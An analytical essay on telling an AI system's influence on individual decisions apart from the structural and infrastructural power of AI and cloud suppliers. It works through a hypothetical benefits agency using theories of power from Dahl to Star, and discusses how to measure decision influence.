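# Structural power and AI influence on decisions: how to tell them apart

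## What counts as influence and what counts as power

Decision influence is the difference an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes to a decision, compared with what people would have decided without it. For example, an official might read a system's recommendation and refuse a benefit claim that she would otherwise have granted. Structural power is the ability to shape what others can choose, and on what terms, by holding a position that they have to take into account. Firms and states that control models, computing, technical standards and access can have this power over the official's employer without intervening in her decision or anyone else's.

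Political scientists debated related distinctions in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly while arguing over who ran American cities, and much of their work applies to AI. Susan Strange, Michael Mann and scholars of business power later developed the structural side further. People confuse AI influence with structural power because the same company often has both. A firm may rent out the model that tips a decision and also be a supplier its customer cannot do without.

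### One agency, three questions

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a year. A rented model reads each file and recommends granting or refusing the claim. A caseworker sees the recommendation and makes the decision. One company rents the model to the agency, and the model runs on computers owned by another company, a cloud host that sells computing to many customers. Both companies are suppliers. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system to make decisions.

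Whether the model changes decisions depends on a counterfactual, meaning what caseworkers would have decided on the same claims without its recommendation. If they follow the recommendation on 95 claims in 100, that doesn't show the model changed those decisions, because they might have decided 94 of the 95 the same way from the file alone.

Control of a system is the ability to change what it outputs, or who may use it and for what. The firm that supplies the model can retrain it. A manager at the agency may be able to change the score above which the screen shows "refuse". *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025), an issues paper for discussion, suggests asking who framed the objective that a system optimises, who chose its data, who set its thresholds and who designed the means of overriding it. In the agency's case, those could easily be four people in three organisations.

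Structural power concerns who sets the terms on which the agency can operate at all. Suppose the cloud host announces that it will double its prices in January, or that it will no longer carry systems that process medical records. The announcement changes no recommendations, but the agency has to pay more, give something up or leave. Whether it can leave depends on its exit option, a usable alternative with its own cost and delay. An analyst could not learn any of this from the data on the 10,000 claims, even if the data were perfect.

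### Dahl: who gets their way

Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) starts from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". A man on an American street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left at a junction does have power over drivers, because most of them would have gone straight on.

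Dahl wanted a full statement of anyone's power to include its base (the resources A can draw on), its means (what A does with them), its scope (which of B's actions respond) and its amount. He defined the amount, M, as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Dahl gives the example of a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so Dahl has no power over Jones's reading by that means. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in 100, so M, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

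Dahl's calculation for Jones also works for the agency. If the agency has a 0.3 chance of signing a three-year renewal when the model firm leaves it alone, and a 0.9 chance when the firm threatens to end technical support, the firm's power over that decision by that means is 0.6. The same subtraction works for caseworkers. If a caseworker refuses a certain kind of claim with probability 0.2 after reading only the file, and 0.5 when the screen also recommends refusal, the recommendation raises the probability of refusal by 0.3. But Dahl confined power to relations among people, in which he included groups, offices and governments, and a model is none of these. So the 0.3 is decision influence. It becomes evidence of somebody's power only when an investigator can name the person or firm that put the recommendation there and could have made it different. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control"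 interchangeably. That suited a paper looking for the idea they share, but here it would hide the difference between decision influence and power.

Dahl was pessimistic about ranking the powerful. A professor can get ten students to a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. Dahl thought nobody could say which has more power unless they were ready to treat the two relationships as comparable, because nobody has a valid way to combine scope, number of people and change in probability into one scale. The same difficulty arises when we ask whether the model firm or the cloud host has more power over the agency. Asking only which has more power over next year's budget avoids or reduces that difficulty.

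Dahl's fieldwork examined disputes. *Power* (Lukes, 2005) describes how Dahl went through decisions in New Haven and recorded whose proposals passed, whose failed and who vetoed other people's. For the agency, this would mean listing the times it and a supplier wanted different things, such as a different price or a different date for a new model version, and counting how often each got its way.

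### Bachrach and Baratz: what never reaches the meeting

That count misses grievances that nobody raises. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes how dominant values, accepted procedures and existing power relations can stop a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. The paper calls this the "mobilization of bias", a phrase borrowed from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. Its example comes from a study of a small town, Springdale, whose school administrators had serious complaints. Nobody had overruled them, but they kept their complaints to themselves because they knew the town's rural values, its custom of settling everything unanimously and the scarcity of professionals among its leaders.

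Bachrach and Baratz argued that although a nondecision can't be observed, the grievance behind it and the customs that keep people from raising it can be. For example, caseworkers at the agency might believe that the model recommends refusal too often for self-employed claimants but never raise it, because the only meeting with the model firm is a quarterly one about invoices and outages. An investigator would interview the caseworkers in private to learn whether they have this grievance, then read three years of minutes to see whether anyone raised it.

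They also defined power more narrowly than Dahl did, requiring a conflict in which B complies out of fear of a sanction. A soldier who halts at a sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries has not yielded to the sentry's power, even if the sentry has a loaded gun. An agency that renews because it fears losing support may sign the same contract as one that renews because it likes the product, so the contract alone does not show whether power was involved.

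Anticipated reactions make the record even harder to interpret. An anticipated reaction occurs when someone changes their behavior because of what they expect another to do, without any request or threat. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept will win every vote, but Bachrach and Baratz deny that these wins show power over Congress. Similarly, if the model firm has agreed to every change the agency has requested, the agency may be requesting only what it expects to get.

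*Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique in the *American Political Science Review*, points out that the idea of nondecisions fails to separate covert control from a general mobilization of bias. For example, meeting minutes may show no discussion of leaving a cloud host either because the host quietly discourages such talk or because the purchasing department has never thought of leaving, but the host caused this only in the first case.

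### Lukes: what people want

Bachrach and Baratz recognized power only where someone had a grievance, even a private one. Lukes thought this excluded the most effective kind of power, because one party can also get its way by shaping what another wants, and then there may be no grievance.

His main evidence is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, equally polluted and with similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and still dominated, did not act until 1962. On Crenson's account, the company hardly had to do anything. Its executives nodded sympathetically at campaigners, and for a long time its reputation for power was enough to stop people raising the issue. Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that air pollution tended not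 to become a major issue where industry had such a reputation.

A claim of this kind needs grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently, and a mechanism that stopped them. Lukes valued the study because it supplies both. He admits that the grounds are sometimes extraordinarily difficult to find. They are weaker than they look even in Gary, because Lukes repeatedly assumes that cleaner air would have cost no jobs, as Baldwin points out in *The Faces of Power Revisited* (2021). If it would have cost jobs, some steelworkers may simply have preferred the wage, without anyone having shaped that preference.

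The same problem arises at an agency whose staff say they are content with the model and cannot imagine working without it. The model firm's training sessions may have taught them to think so, or the model may be good. The closest equivalent to Crenson's test would be to look at a similar agency with several competing suppliers and see whether its caseworkers ask for more. Baldwin's objection applies there too. Would the contented staff still want a different model if switching added three months to the backlog?

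It is doubtful that these are three rival theories. Baldwin argues that Dahl's 1957 concept already covers agenda control and the shaping of wants, and that Bachrach and Baratz criticized only one of the six working measures in Dahl's New Haven book. According to Baldwin, Lukes has since conceded that the concept is this broad but maintains that the broad concept did not drive Dahl's research. The dispute matters less to someone investigating the agency than it did to the disputants, because an investigator can use Dahl's counterfactual as the test throughout and also apply it in the places his critics identified.

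Tumin and Edelmann propose another "face" of power, pre-emptive power, for systems that act on forecasts before anyone reaches a visible decision, and they describe the systems themselves as exercising the influence. This is partly helpful, because if the model also sorts the queue, claims at the bottom may wait for months without being refused. But that is an effect on decisions and their timing, which researchers could measure by comparison with an unsorted queue. It seems a mistake to attribute power to the queue when a person chose the sorting rule. Lukes attributes power only to individual or collective agents, so on his view "the cloud" has none, though a company that owns a large part of it might.

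His second edition is also the better guide to that company. Lukes defines power there as a capacity, so a host that has never threatened anyone may still have it. He also distinguishes power from resources, observing that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and found that it was not enough. A host's market share is a resource, and whether it gives the host power over this agency depends on what the agency could do instead. Profits are also a poor guide to power. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, ask when people who benefit from an outcome should be called lucky rather than powerful. If a recession doubles the number of claims and the host bills the agency more as a result, the extra profit does not show that the host has power.

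### Four versions of the agency

Decision influence depends on what happens to claims, while structural power depends on the agency's alternatives. Either can change without the other, as four variants of the agency illustrate (all the figures are invented).

Start with a model that is decisive and easy to replace. Without it, caseworkers would have decided 1,500 of the 10,000 claims the other way. Five firms rent out models that do the job equally well, though, and the agency could switch in two weeks. If the present firm doubles its price, it loses the customer. Claimants have every reason to care what this model outputs, and the firm has almost no hold over the agency. (It could still do harm before anyone noticed, by altering the model. That is a matter of control, and switching suppliers helps only after somebody has spotted the change.)

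Now suppose that the agency gives up the model and its caseworkers go back to reading files unaided. The cloud host still holds the files, the payment system and the staff accounts, and moving them would take eighteen months. No AI system changes any claim, and the host plays no part in deciding claims, but it can still raise its prices, restrict what the agency may run or close the account. The agency depends heavily on the host, where dependence means how much the agency would lose if the host withdrew, given the alternatives.

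Influence and power can both be high at once. For example, one firm trains a model on the agency's past files, under a contract that stops the agency from taking the trained model elsewhere. The model again changes the outcome of 1,500 claims a year, and building a replacement would take two years, during which the agency would miss its legal deadlines. This is probably the case most people picture when they talk about AI and power, which may be why they treat influence and power as the same thing. The two still need separate evidence, because the 1,500 figure has to come from comparing decisions and the two-year estimate from contracts and engineers' estimates.

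A firm's model might draft acknowledgement letters for an agency, which caseworkers send before anyone has looked at the merits of a claim. The agency could use its existing standard template instead. Neither the model's influence on decisions nor the firm's power over the agency is worth an inquiry.

### Choosing a remedy

Suppose a tribunal finds that the model recommends refusal too often for self-employed claimants. The firm behind the model corrects it, and 400 people a year receive money they would otherwise have gone without. The correction was worth making, but the agency still can't leave its cloud host any faster, and the host can still change its prices just as freely.

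A ministry that worries about dependence might instead pay to move to a different host and model firm. The caseworkers would still have eight minutes for each file and would still accept nearly everything the screen recommends, but the recommendations would come from another model with different errors. More time per file, better training or a different screen would help, but changing suppliers provides none of these.

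Changing one supplier may not even end an agency's dependence. Lukes describes cases in which two actors each do enough to bring about a result, so removing either one would not change it. Suppose the agency wants to publish its error rates, but both its AI model supplier's licence and its cloud host's terms forbid it. If the agency replaces only the model supplier, it still cannot publish.

The distinction also affects whom to hold responsible. Lukes takes from the philosopher Peter Morriss the point that people can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked the power to act otherwise. The cloud host can fairly make that defence when a claim is wrongly refused, but the manager who set the refusal threshold cannot. If the host's price uses up the agency's budget, the manager can make the defence and the host cannot. Sometimes no supplier is to blame. Lukes warns against assuming that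 anyone who lacks power must be dominated by someone, and the agency may be stuck with its host because it dismissed its own engineers ten years ago. Punishing the host would then achieve little, because the agency needs a second place to run its systems. On Lukes's account, a minister who could pay for one and does not is also powerful.

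## Accounts of structural and infrastructural power, and which to use

A company can own a great deal and still have little power over a particular customer, so an account of structural power has to explain how a position gives its holder power over others. Political scientists and sociologists disagree about who has this power (states, firms, or everyone with money to invest) and where it comes from, and some of their claims are much easier to test than others.

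### Strange: who decides how things are done

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, contrasted two kinds of power in *States and Markets* (1988). Relational power is close to Dahl's idea of power, and Germany used it in 1940 when it made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory. Structural power is the power "to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). One of Strange's examples was Lloyd's, the London insurance market, where small insurers sell large risks on to bigger ones. Anyone who needs insurance has to accept this practice, though nobody at Lloyd's orders them to.

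Strange traced structural power to control over four things: security, production, credit and knowledge (in which she included beliefs and ideas). She called the arrangements around each a structure. People who can protect others from violence, or threaten them with it, gain a say in unrelated matters such as who gets food. Whoever decides what an economy produces, how and on what terms has power over the people who make their living producing it. Control of credit matters because modern investment depends much more on loans that lenders create than on saved profits, so anyone whose promises others trust can spend before earning. People who have knowledge that others want can withhold it or set the terms of access. Strange didn't rank the four. She drew them as the faces of a pyramid, each supporting the others, and disagreed with the political economist Robert Cox, who treated production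 as the basis of everything else.

All four structures bear on AI. A firm that trains a model nobody else can reproduce, and rents it out without releasing it, controls access to knowledge. The same firm may depend on lenders who trust it to repay its data-centre loans, and on a government that lets it sell abroad. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies Strange's theory in this way and finds structural power in control of finance, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms as well as models and data. Herrera presents these as conceptual propositions for other researchers to test. According to the archive entry *Structural Power, Power*, Strange gave technology a larger part in 1991, when she added it, along with states and markets, to the factors that condition the four structures.

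As *The evolving global production structure* points out, she also thought that the location of productive capacity matters far less than the location of the people who make the key decisions about it. If a cloud host builds a data centre ten miles from the benefits agency, but executives on another continent still decide what may run there and at what price, the agency depends on them as much as it did before.

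Power from any of the four sources changes the range of choices open to others without pressing them to pick one. The change can be an addition. In the 1950s and 1960s, oil companies could offer oil-producing states royalties far larger than any other income those states could expect. The governments were free to refuse, but refusing had become very expensive, and for most of them expelling the companies would have cost more than they could bear. The companies' hold weakened once the states had learned the oil business and had used the royalties to strengthen their own finances. (A benefits agency that used a cheap first contract to train its own engineers would be taking the same route.)

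Strange looked for holders of structural power well outside government, and even discussed the Mafia. Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, stress that she always treated who has it in a given situation as a question to investigate. That approach is good, but her theory gives an investigator little help in answering the question. They concede that Strange never defined "structure", and define it themselves as, roughly, a set of institutional arrangements that ties an area of activity to a particular way of making decisions. They also report Carla Norrlöf's criticisms that Strange's benchmarks lack precision and that she gives no compelling account of how the structures interact. To address these problems, they treat knowledge as running through the other three structures, and study the bargains among the people and organisations that make decisions.

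Evidence against a claim of structural power has to come from the people supposedly subject to it. If the agency's host changed its terms and its customers moved to another host at about the same price, the host would not be deciding how things are done for them, whatever it owns. Strange's four structures probably work best as a list of places to look, because an investigator who has read only the software contract may have missed an export licence or a loan.

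### Lindblom: why governments heed investors

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, helped to found pluralism, the theory that public decisions come out of bargaining among many competing groups. He later decided that business was unlike the other groups. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* summarises the argument of Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest, where to build, which technology to use and how to organise the work. Customers can veto a firm's decisions by refusing to buy, but the firm takes the initiative. High unemployment or inflation can bring down a government, which can't order firms to invest and so has to induce them. Officials therefore learn to consider how any proposal will affect business. Lindblom wrote that an official who gives way for this reason "does not have to be bribed, duped,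 or pressured to do so".

Lindblom later compared the market to a prison. Farrelly (2007) illustrates the comparison by asking why no government doubles the minimum wage overnight. Unemployment would rise or the economy would slow, and this would punish the government without anyone deciding to punish it, because each employer would only have to do what had become most profitable.

Instrumental power, by contrast, is influence that someone seeks through deliberate acts such as lobbying, donating money or using personal access to officials. *How does business power operate?* (Babic, Huijzer and colleagues, 2022) traces the distinction between structural and instrumental power to disputes in the 1970s and 1980s about the state under capitalism. One side held that capitalists control the state by holding its key positions. The other held that the state has to serve capitalists whoever holds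 those positions, because capitalists can stop investing. Researchers have usually treated instrumental power as direct and observable, and structural power as indirect and hard to observe.

Suppose a ministry drafts a rule that would require AI firms to publish the error rates of systems that help decide benefit claims. If a firm's lobbyist persuades the minister to drop the rule, the firm has used instrumental power, and the minister's diary may record the meeting. If officials drop the rule unasked because they expect the firm would respond to it by building its next research centre abroad, the firm's power is structural, and there is no meeting to record. This second case is an example of anticipated reaction.

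Both kinds are often present in one case. Blokland discusses the car factory that Tesla opened in March 2022 in Brandenburg, a German state of about two and a half million people that many residents had left after reunification. Tesla had ample personal access to the state government. The economy minister met Elon Musk and his family, then wrote publicly of "an atmosphere of mutual trust". But Tesla planned to start with 12,000 employees, and a firm bringing that many jobs would probably have been welcomed without any meetings. The welcome also had limits. Tesla missed its planned production date of July 2021 and still had only provisional permits at the start of 2022, as environmental tests and appeals continued.

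Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, whom Babic and colleagues quote, see a limit to what structural power can explain. The prospect of disinvestment can set a government's agenda and rule out some alternatives, but it "cannot tell governments what to do". They treat this prospect as a signal and argue that the choice of a specific policy depends on instrumental power. In the ministry's case, fear of losing the research centre might convince everyone that the draft rule has to change. They would still have to decide whether to delay the rule by two years, exempt small models or let firms report their errors to a regulator in confidence. Somebody has to suggest one of these options, and a firm with a lobbyist in the building has a good chance of doing so first.

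Hacker and Pierson's division between signal and choice is perhaps too sharp. If a ministry has only two options and one of them would drive the investment away, the signal nearly determines the choice. The division is still useful, because showing that the agency feared losing its supplier doesn't yet explain why it signed for three years instead of two.

Threats to leave are hard to classify. A chief executive who tells a minister that the firm may move abroad is acting deliberately, but the threat works only if the minister believes the firm could move. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke therefore distinguish automatic from strategic uses of structural power, as Babic and colleagues explain. On Tasha Fairfield's account, which they also discuss, structural power depends crucially on what policy makers perceive, whatever the firm would really do. An official who wrongly believes that the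 agency has no other possible host will give way, while one who has overlooked a real dependence may start a dispute that the agency can't win. An investigator therefore needs to know both how long the agency would take to leave its host and how long officials thought it would take.

Lindblom attributed the privileged position to business in general. Later researchers argued that it depends on a firm's exit options, since a firm that can move cheaply to another country can make a stronger threat than one that can't. They added that it also depends on circumstances, because a war, an epidemic or a depression changes what a state needs from firms and what it can offer them. The claim would fail in a particular case if officials had expected no loss of investment, or if their papers showed that they dropped the rule for another reason, such as a court judgment.

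### States and firms depend on each other

An AI firm also depends on the state for things such as permission to operate and courts that will enforce its contracts. In The New York Review of Books' summary, Lindblom held that markets exist only under the protection of political authority, and that every form of authority uses markets.

*Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper, 2017) treats structural power as a set of mutual dependencies between business and the state. Earlier scholars who compared countries had stressed how much states depend on the holders of capital, but struggled to explain why business so often lost. Mainstream scholars of international relations focused on large states and neglected large companies.

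*Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) gives the example of American banking. The American economy depended so heavily on its largest banks that many people thought them too big to fail. But those banks make most of their money in the United States, so they in turn depend on American authorities leaving them alone. Scholars in one field had described the United States as hopelessly captured by large firms, while scholars in another had described it as a colossus that pursues banks across borders. Culpepper thinks both descriptions are true to a significant degree.

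For the benefits agency, this means that knowing it would need eighteen months to leave its cloud host is only half of what an investigator needs. The host's losses matter too. If the agency brings in a thousandth of the host's revenue, the host would hardly notice its departure. If the finance ministry buys computing for every department, and the departments together bring in a tenth of the revenue, the ministry can bargain where the agency couldn't. The agency would still take just as long to leave. (The sociologist Richard Emerson's theory of dependence supplies a way to compare the two sides.)

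When two parties depend on each other so much that a break would ruin both, each has a great deal of power over the other, though each may be afraid to use it. Dependence can also be one-sided. A supplier might sell so little in a country that it could withdraw without harming itself, while the country's hospitals would stop working without it. The supplier would still have structural power, but of the one-sided kind that older writers described, so an investigator has to check whether the dependence is mutual before relying on Culpepper's version.

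Culpepper also expects some companies to gain leverage over the state when others don't, and some states to be able to play companies off against each other. A ministry can do this when two capable model firms are bidding for its work, but even a much richer ministry can't if only one firm's software can read its files.

### Exits and positions in networks

Farrell and Newman (2016), in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, ask why some firms can leave more easily than others. They call the ability to shape exit options "structuring power", and both states and firms can have it. European privacy regulators extended their rules beyond Europe's borders and got other jurisdictions to change theirs, so firms that might have moved overseas to escape European standards still had to meet them. In accounting, by contrast, firms used their influence over international standards to reduce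 the differences between European and American rules, which gave them more opportunity to leave.

The same thing happens on a small scale in purchasing. If the agency's contract lets it take its files away in a common format, whoever secured that clause gave the agency a way to leave years before anyone needed it. If the host stores the files in its own format, the host has shaped the agency's options without mentioning the possibility of leaving.

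*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), a later paper by the same two political scientists, examines positions in networks. Payments and data often pass through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the system that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's main case is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

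In such cases a state has the power, and the firm that runs the hub may be acting unwillingly. This matters to an agency whose cloud host is a foreign company, because good relations with the host do not protect it from the host's government. Surveillance and exclusion also need separate remedies. If the agency encrypts its stored files and keeps the only keys, neither the host nor its government can read them there, but either can still stop the service. A second copy of the system with another host would keep the agency running, but would not hide the files at the first. A workable route around the hub, or the lack of any legal means for the government to give the order, is evidence against the claim that the state has this power.

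### Mann's infrastructural power, and the version for firms

Writers on AI use "infrastructural power" in two senses. A state has one kind, and a firm can have the other over a state.

Michael Mann, a historical sociologist, introduced the term "infrastructural power" in 1984 for a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions there. He contrasted it with despotic power, which is what rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups in society. A Chinese emperor had enough despotic power to order the execution of almost anyone within reach, but he had no means of finding out what a distant villager earned each month and taxing it. A modern elected government has to negotiate over most things, but it can take income tax out of wages before workers see the money, and it can carry out a decision almost anywhere in its territory. Infrastructural power rests on practical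 techniques such as literacy, record-keeping, coinage and fast communication.

The benefits agency is a small part of that capacity. If the rented model lets the same staff decide 14,000 claims a year instead of 10,000, the state's infrastructural power has probably grown. It hasn't grown if the extra decisions are recorded but not carried out, and claimants wait as long for their money as before.

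Benjamin Braun, a political economist, applied the idea to finance. A central bank affects most of the interest rates people pay indirectly, by acting in certain markets and relying on them to carry the effect into the rest of the economy. Braun studied the European Central Bank's reliance on two markets, one in repurchase agreements (short-term loans secured on bonds) and one in securities that banks make from bundles of loans. He argued that a public body that governs through a market acquires a reason to protect it, and that the European Central Bank supported both markets after the 2008 financial crisis. Financial firms gained leverage over the bank because it relied on their systems to do its work.

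One contract can increase both kinds of infrastructural power. If the rented model helps the agency reach more claimants, the state gains infrastructural power in Mann's sense. If the agency then can't do without the model, the firm that owns it gains private infrastructural power over the state. Either kind can also grow without the other. An agency that built an equally good model with its own staff and machines would extend the state's reach without giving any firm power over it. An agency that spent two years moving to a new supplier's system, and then processed no more claims than before, would have given the supplier power over it without extending the state's reach. A report that AI has increased "infrastructural power" in government is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies who holds that power.

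Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, applies the private sense to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and finds three ways in which they attempt to exercise such power:

- **Vertical integration:** each company offers computing, development tools and finished AI services as layers that fit together, so a customer who takes one has a reason to take the next and finds it harder to leave.
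- **Complementary innovation:** outside developers build their own products on the platform and so carry it into new fields.
- **Abstraction:** the companies package complicated technology as simple services. This saves customers work, but it also hides how the systems function, and public authorities then find them harder to evaluate.

The evidence comes mostly from archived product pages, company blogs and press releases from January 2017 to April 2021. Luitse acknowledges that the companies wrote this material to serve their own interests, and that it doesn't reveal the controls that are likely to lie in contracts and terms of use. It is good evidence of what the companies built and how they wanted customers to use it, but weaker evidence of power over any particular customer, because a product page can't show that someone tried to leave and failed. An engineer would learn more about the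 agency's position by testing how much of its software would run unchanged on another host.

Equating power with the resources behind it is a mistake that Peter Morriss called the vehicle fallacy. People tend to make it with data centres, patents and stores of data because these are easy to count. But two hosts with identical data centres can have very different amounts of power over the agency if its engineers happened to write its software so that it runs on only one host.

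### Star: infrastructure that nobody notices

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star studied infrastructure by watching people work. She and Karen Ruhleder studied a computer system for biologists in many laboratories who worked on the same species of worm. In their 1996 paper, they describe infrastructure as a relationship between people and a thing. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook, who turns on the tap and thinks about dinner, but it is a problem to solve for a city planner. Newcomers learn to take a group's infrastructure for granted as they become members, and people generally notice it only when it breaks.

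Drawing on this work, Herrera says technology becomes infrastructural when others organise their practices around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. Size alone doesn't determine whether a technology is infrastructural.

If an investigator asked caseworkers at the agency what they depended on, they would probably mention the model, because they see its recommendations all day. Few would mention the service that checks their passwords. But if that service failed, nobody could open a file, whereas caseworkers could still decide claims without the model. Outage logs and interviews with on-call technicians can therefore reveal dependence that a survey of users would miss.

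Star's work is less useful for finding out who has power. The password service might be free software that the agency runs on its own machines, in which case no outside firm gains from its importance. An outage can also exaggerate dependence because it shows the effects of losing a service suddenly. With six months' notice, the agency might replace it quite cheaply.

### Objections to the concept

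A defeat for business doesn't by itself refute a claim of structural power, though an old objection to the theory is that business often loses. Governments pass safety laws and refuse permits, and Babic and colleagues chose as their case a tax cut that large multinationals failed to get in the Netherlands in 2018. Lindblom answered this objection in 1977. He claimed only that firms get "a great deal", not that they always get their way, and that recession or stagnation follows when they don't get enough. Under the conditional versions of the theory, firms should even be expected to lose wherever they can't leave or the state can manage without them. A host that loses an argument over a 10 per cent price rise may still have stopped the agency from asking for a cut.

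But replies like that invite a worse objection, that nothing could refute the claim. Whether a firm wins or loses, one can say it had structural power, since a loss can be explained by saying it didn't have enough. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Blokland cites, compared Lindblom's argument to Catch-22, because in it democracy suffers when business gets its way and the economy suffers when it doesn't. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by taking a case in which business succeeded, ruling out lobbying and other rival explanations, and attributing the result to structural power because no other explanation is left. This is shaky, because an explanation nobody thought of would not have been ruled out either.

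It is better to write down a prediction before the renewal date. An investigator could predict that the agency will accept the host's new price because leaving takes eighteen months, and that a similar agency that can leave in two weeks will refuse it. If both accept or both refuse, the explanation from dependence has failed the test. One pair of agencies wouldn't settle much, but the comparison could at least produce evidence against the explanation.

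The word "structural" can also hide who acts, as in "The structure of the market prevented it." Culpepper blames the adjective for almost removing agency from such explanations, and insists that structural power need not be automatic or determine the outcome. Guzzini (1993) pointed out that scholars had been using "structural power" for several different things, including indirect power through institutions and power that its holder doesn't intend to exercise. He proposed a stricter vocabulary that keeps "power" for agents, as Lukes does, and uses "governance" for effects that no particular agent produces.

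Guzzini's proposal is useful in practice for thinking about AI suppliers. Suppose forty agencies each buy the most popular claims software because the others have it. After a few years, every new caseworker has trained on it and no agency wants to be the only one using something else. Nobody planned this outcome, so Guzzini would call it governance. If the vendor then triples the licence fee because it knows the agencies can't easily switch, it is using power.

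Keith Dowding, a rational-choice theorist, would attribute some of these cases to luck. In a passage that Lukes and Haglund quote, he describes luck as something that "enables some to get what they want without trying", and argues that failure to understand it misled much of the earlier debate. Luck fits the host that bills more because a recession has brought in more claims. But a host may also get what it wants without trying because officials are afraid of what it might do, and "luck" seems an odd name for that. It would help to know whether the host could have got a different result if it had wanted one.

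The newer accounts have also largely dropped class. The idea of structural power has roots in Marxist political economy, which argued about how the owners of capital prevail over a whole society. Culpepper expects future research to focus more on particular states and large firms, and less on how capitalism favours all businesses in the same way. This focus suits the study of AI suppliers in one respect, since they compete with each other and may want different laws.

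Suppose all five firms able to supply the agency's model refuse to let customers publish error rates, because they would all rather buyers didn't know them. A study of the agency's dependence on its present supplier would correctly find almost none, since the agency can switch in two weeks, but it would miss the interest the five firms share.

In recent work, Luitse defines infrastructural power partly by the strategic aim of reproducing and enforcing capitalist relations. An investigator may find that aim much harder to establish than the leverage. It seems more practical to leave purpose out of the definition, start with the particular firm, and then find out what it and its competitors all want. That wider inquiry should include claimants and caseworkers, who take no part when a state and a supplier bargain.

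### Choosing an account

For most questions about an AI supplier and one of its customers, mutual dependence is the best account to start with, because it gives an investigator something to check on both sides. Lindblom's argument is more useful when a government is writing rules for suppliers than when it is buying from them. If another government can give the supplier orders, the network argument matters most, even if the supplier and the customer are on good terms. An investigator can combine the accounts, provided they keep track of who is supposed to hold the power in each.

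| Account | Question it answers best about an AI supplier | Finding that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strange | Which things that others need does the supplier control: security, production, credit or knowledge? | Customers can get the same thing elsewhere on similar terms |
| Lindblom | Does a government soften its rules because it expects the supplier to invest elsewhere? | Officials expected no loss, or changed the rule for another reason |
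| Hacker and Pierson | Who picked this concession from those that would have kept the investment? | Only one concession would have kept it, so nobody had to pick |
| Culpepper | How much would the supplier and the customer each lose if they parted? | Either side could leave at almost no cost |
| Farrell and Newman | Who shaped the customer's exits, and can a government use the supplier to watch customers or cut them off? | Customers have another route, or the government has no legal means of giving the order |
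| Mann | Does the supplier's system help the state to carry out its decisions? | Decisions reach the public no faster and no more widely than before |
| Braun and Luitse | Does the supplier gain leverage because others work through its systems? | Customers can move their work elsewhere cheaply |
| Star | What would stop if the supplier's service failed? | Staff carry on much as usual during an outage |

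## Measuring how much an AI system changes decisions

To measure how much a model's recommendation influences a caseworker, an investigator would have to compare her decisions on the same claim with and without it. The investigator can observe only one of these decisions, because a caseworker who has read the recommendation can't decide the claim as if she hadn't. Researchers estimate the other decision from other claims, from other officials, or from what the same official thought a few minutes earlier, before she saw the recommendation. Any of these estimates can mislead, and their accuracy depends heavily on choices the investigator makes before collecting data.

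### Decision, comparison, unit and outcome

Researchers first have to choose which decision to study. At the benefits agency, a model might change whether a claimant gets money, how much she gets or how long she waits. A study of refusals alone would miss changes in the amount or the wait.

The comparison needs as much care, because "without the model" could mean that caseworkers read the file unaided, go back to an older scoring tool or ask a senior colleague, and these can give very different answers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people held a text conversation and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People whom an AI system had tried to persuade gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had chatted with one about a neutral topic. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence over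 the same baseline, so the AI's advantage over them was 14.7 pence. The larger figure is relevant to a charity with no canvassers, and the smaller to one thinking of replacing its canvassers.

Old records are a tempting comparison because the agency already has them. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, show how they can mislead. They built an assistant for the Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. It drafts follow-up questions for a claimant or a former employer. Eight officials worked through past claims, with the assistant in some weeks and without it in others, and reviewers compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions that officials had really sent at the time in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the old questions in 31%. (There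 were only 90 of these comparisons, and the p-value was 0.1, so chance could explain the gap.)

Within the trial, though, the assistant made no detectable difference to the quality of officials' drafts, and the average time saving of four seconds was not statistically significant. Officials working without the assistant also beat the historical questions, by 56% to 26%. They may have been better than average, since they weren't chosen at random. They also had no backlog to clear, and they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (a Hawthorne effect). An agency that compared the new drafts only with its archive would have credited the assistant with this improvement. Asking users wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because all eight officials called the assistant useful.

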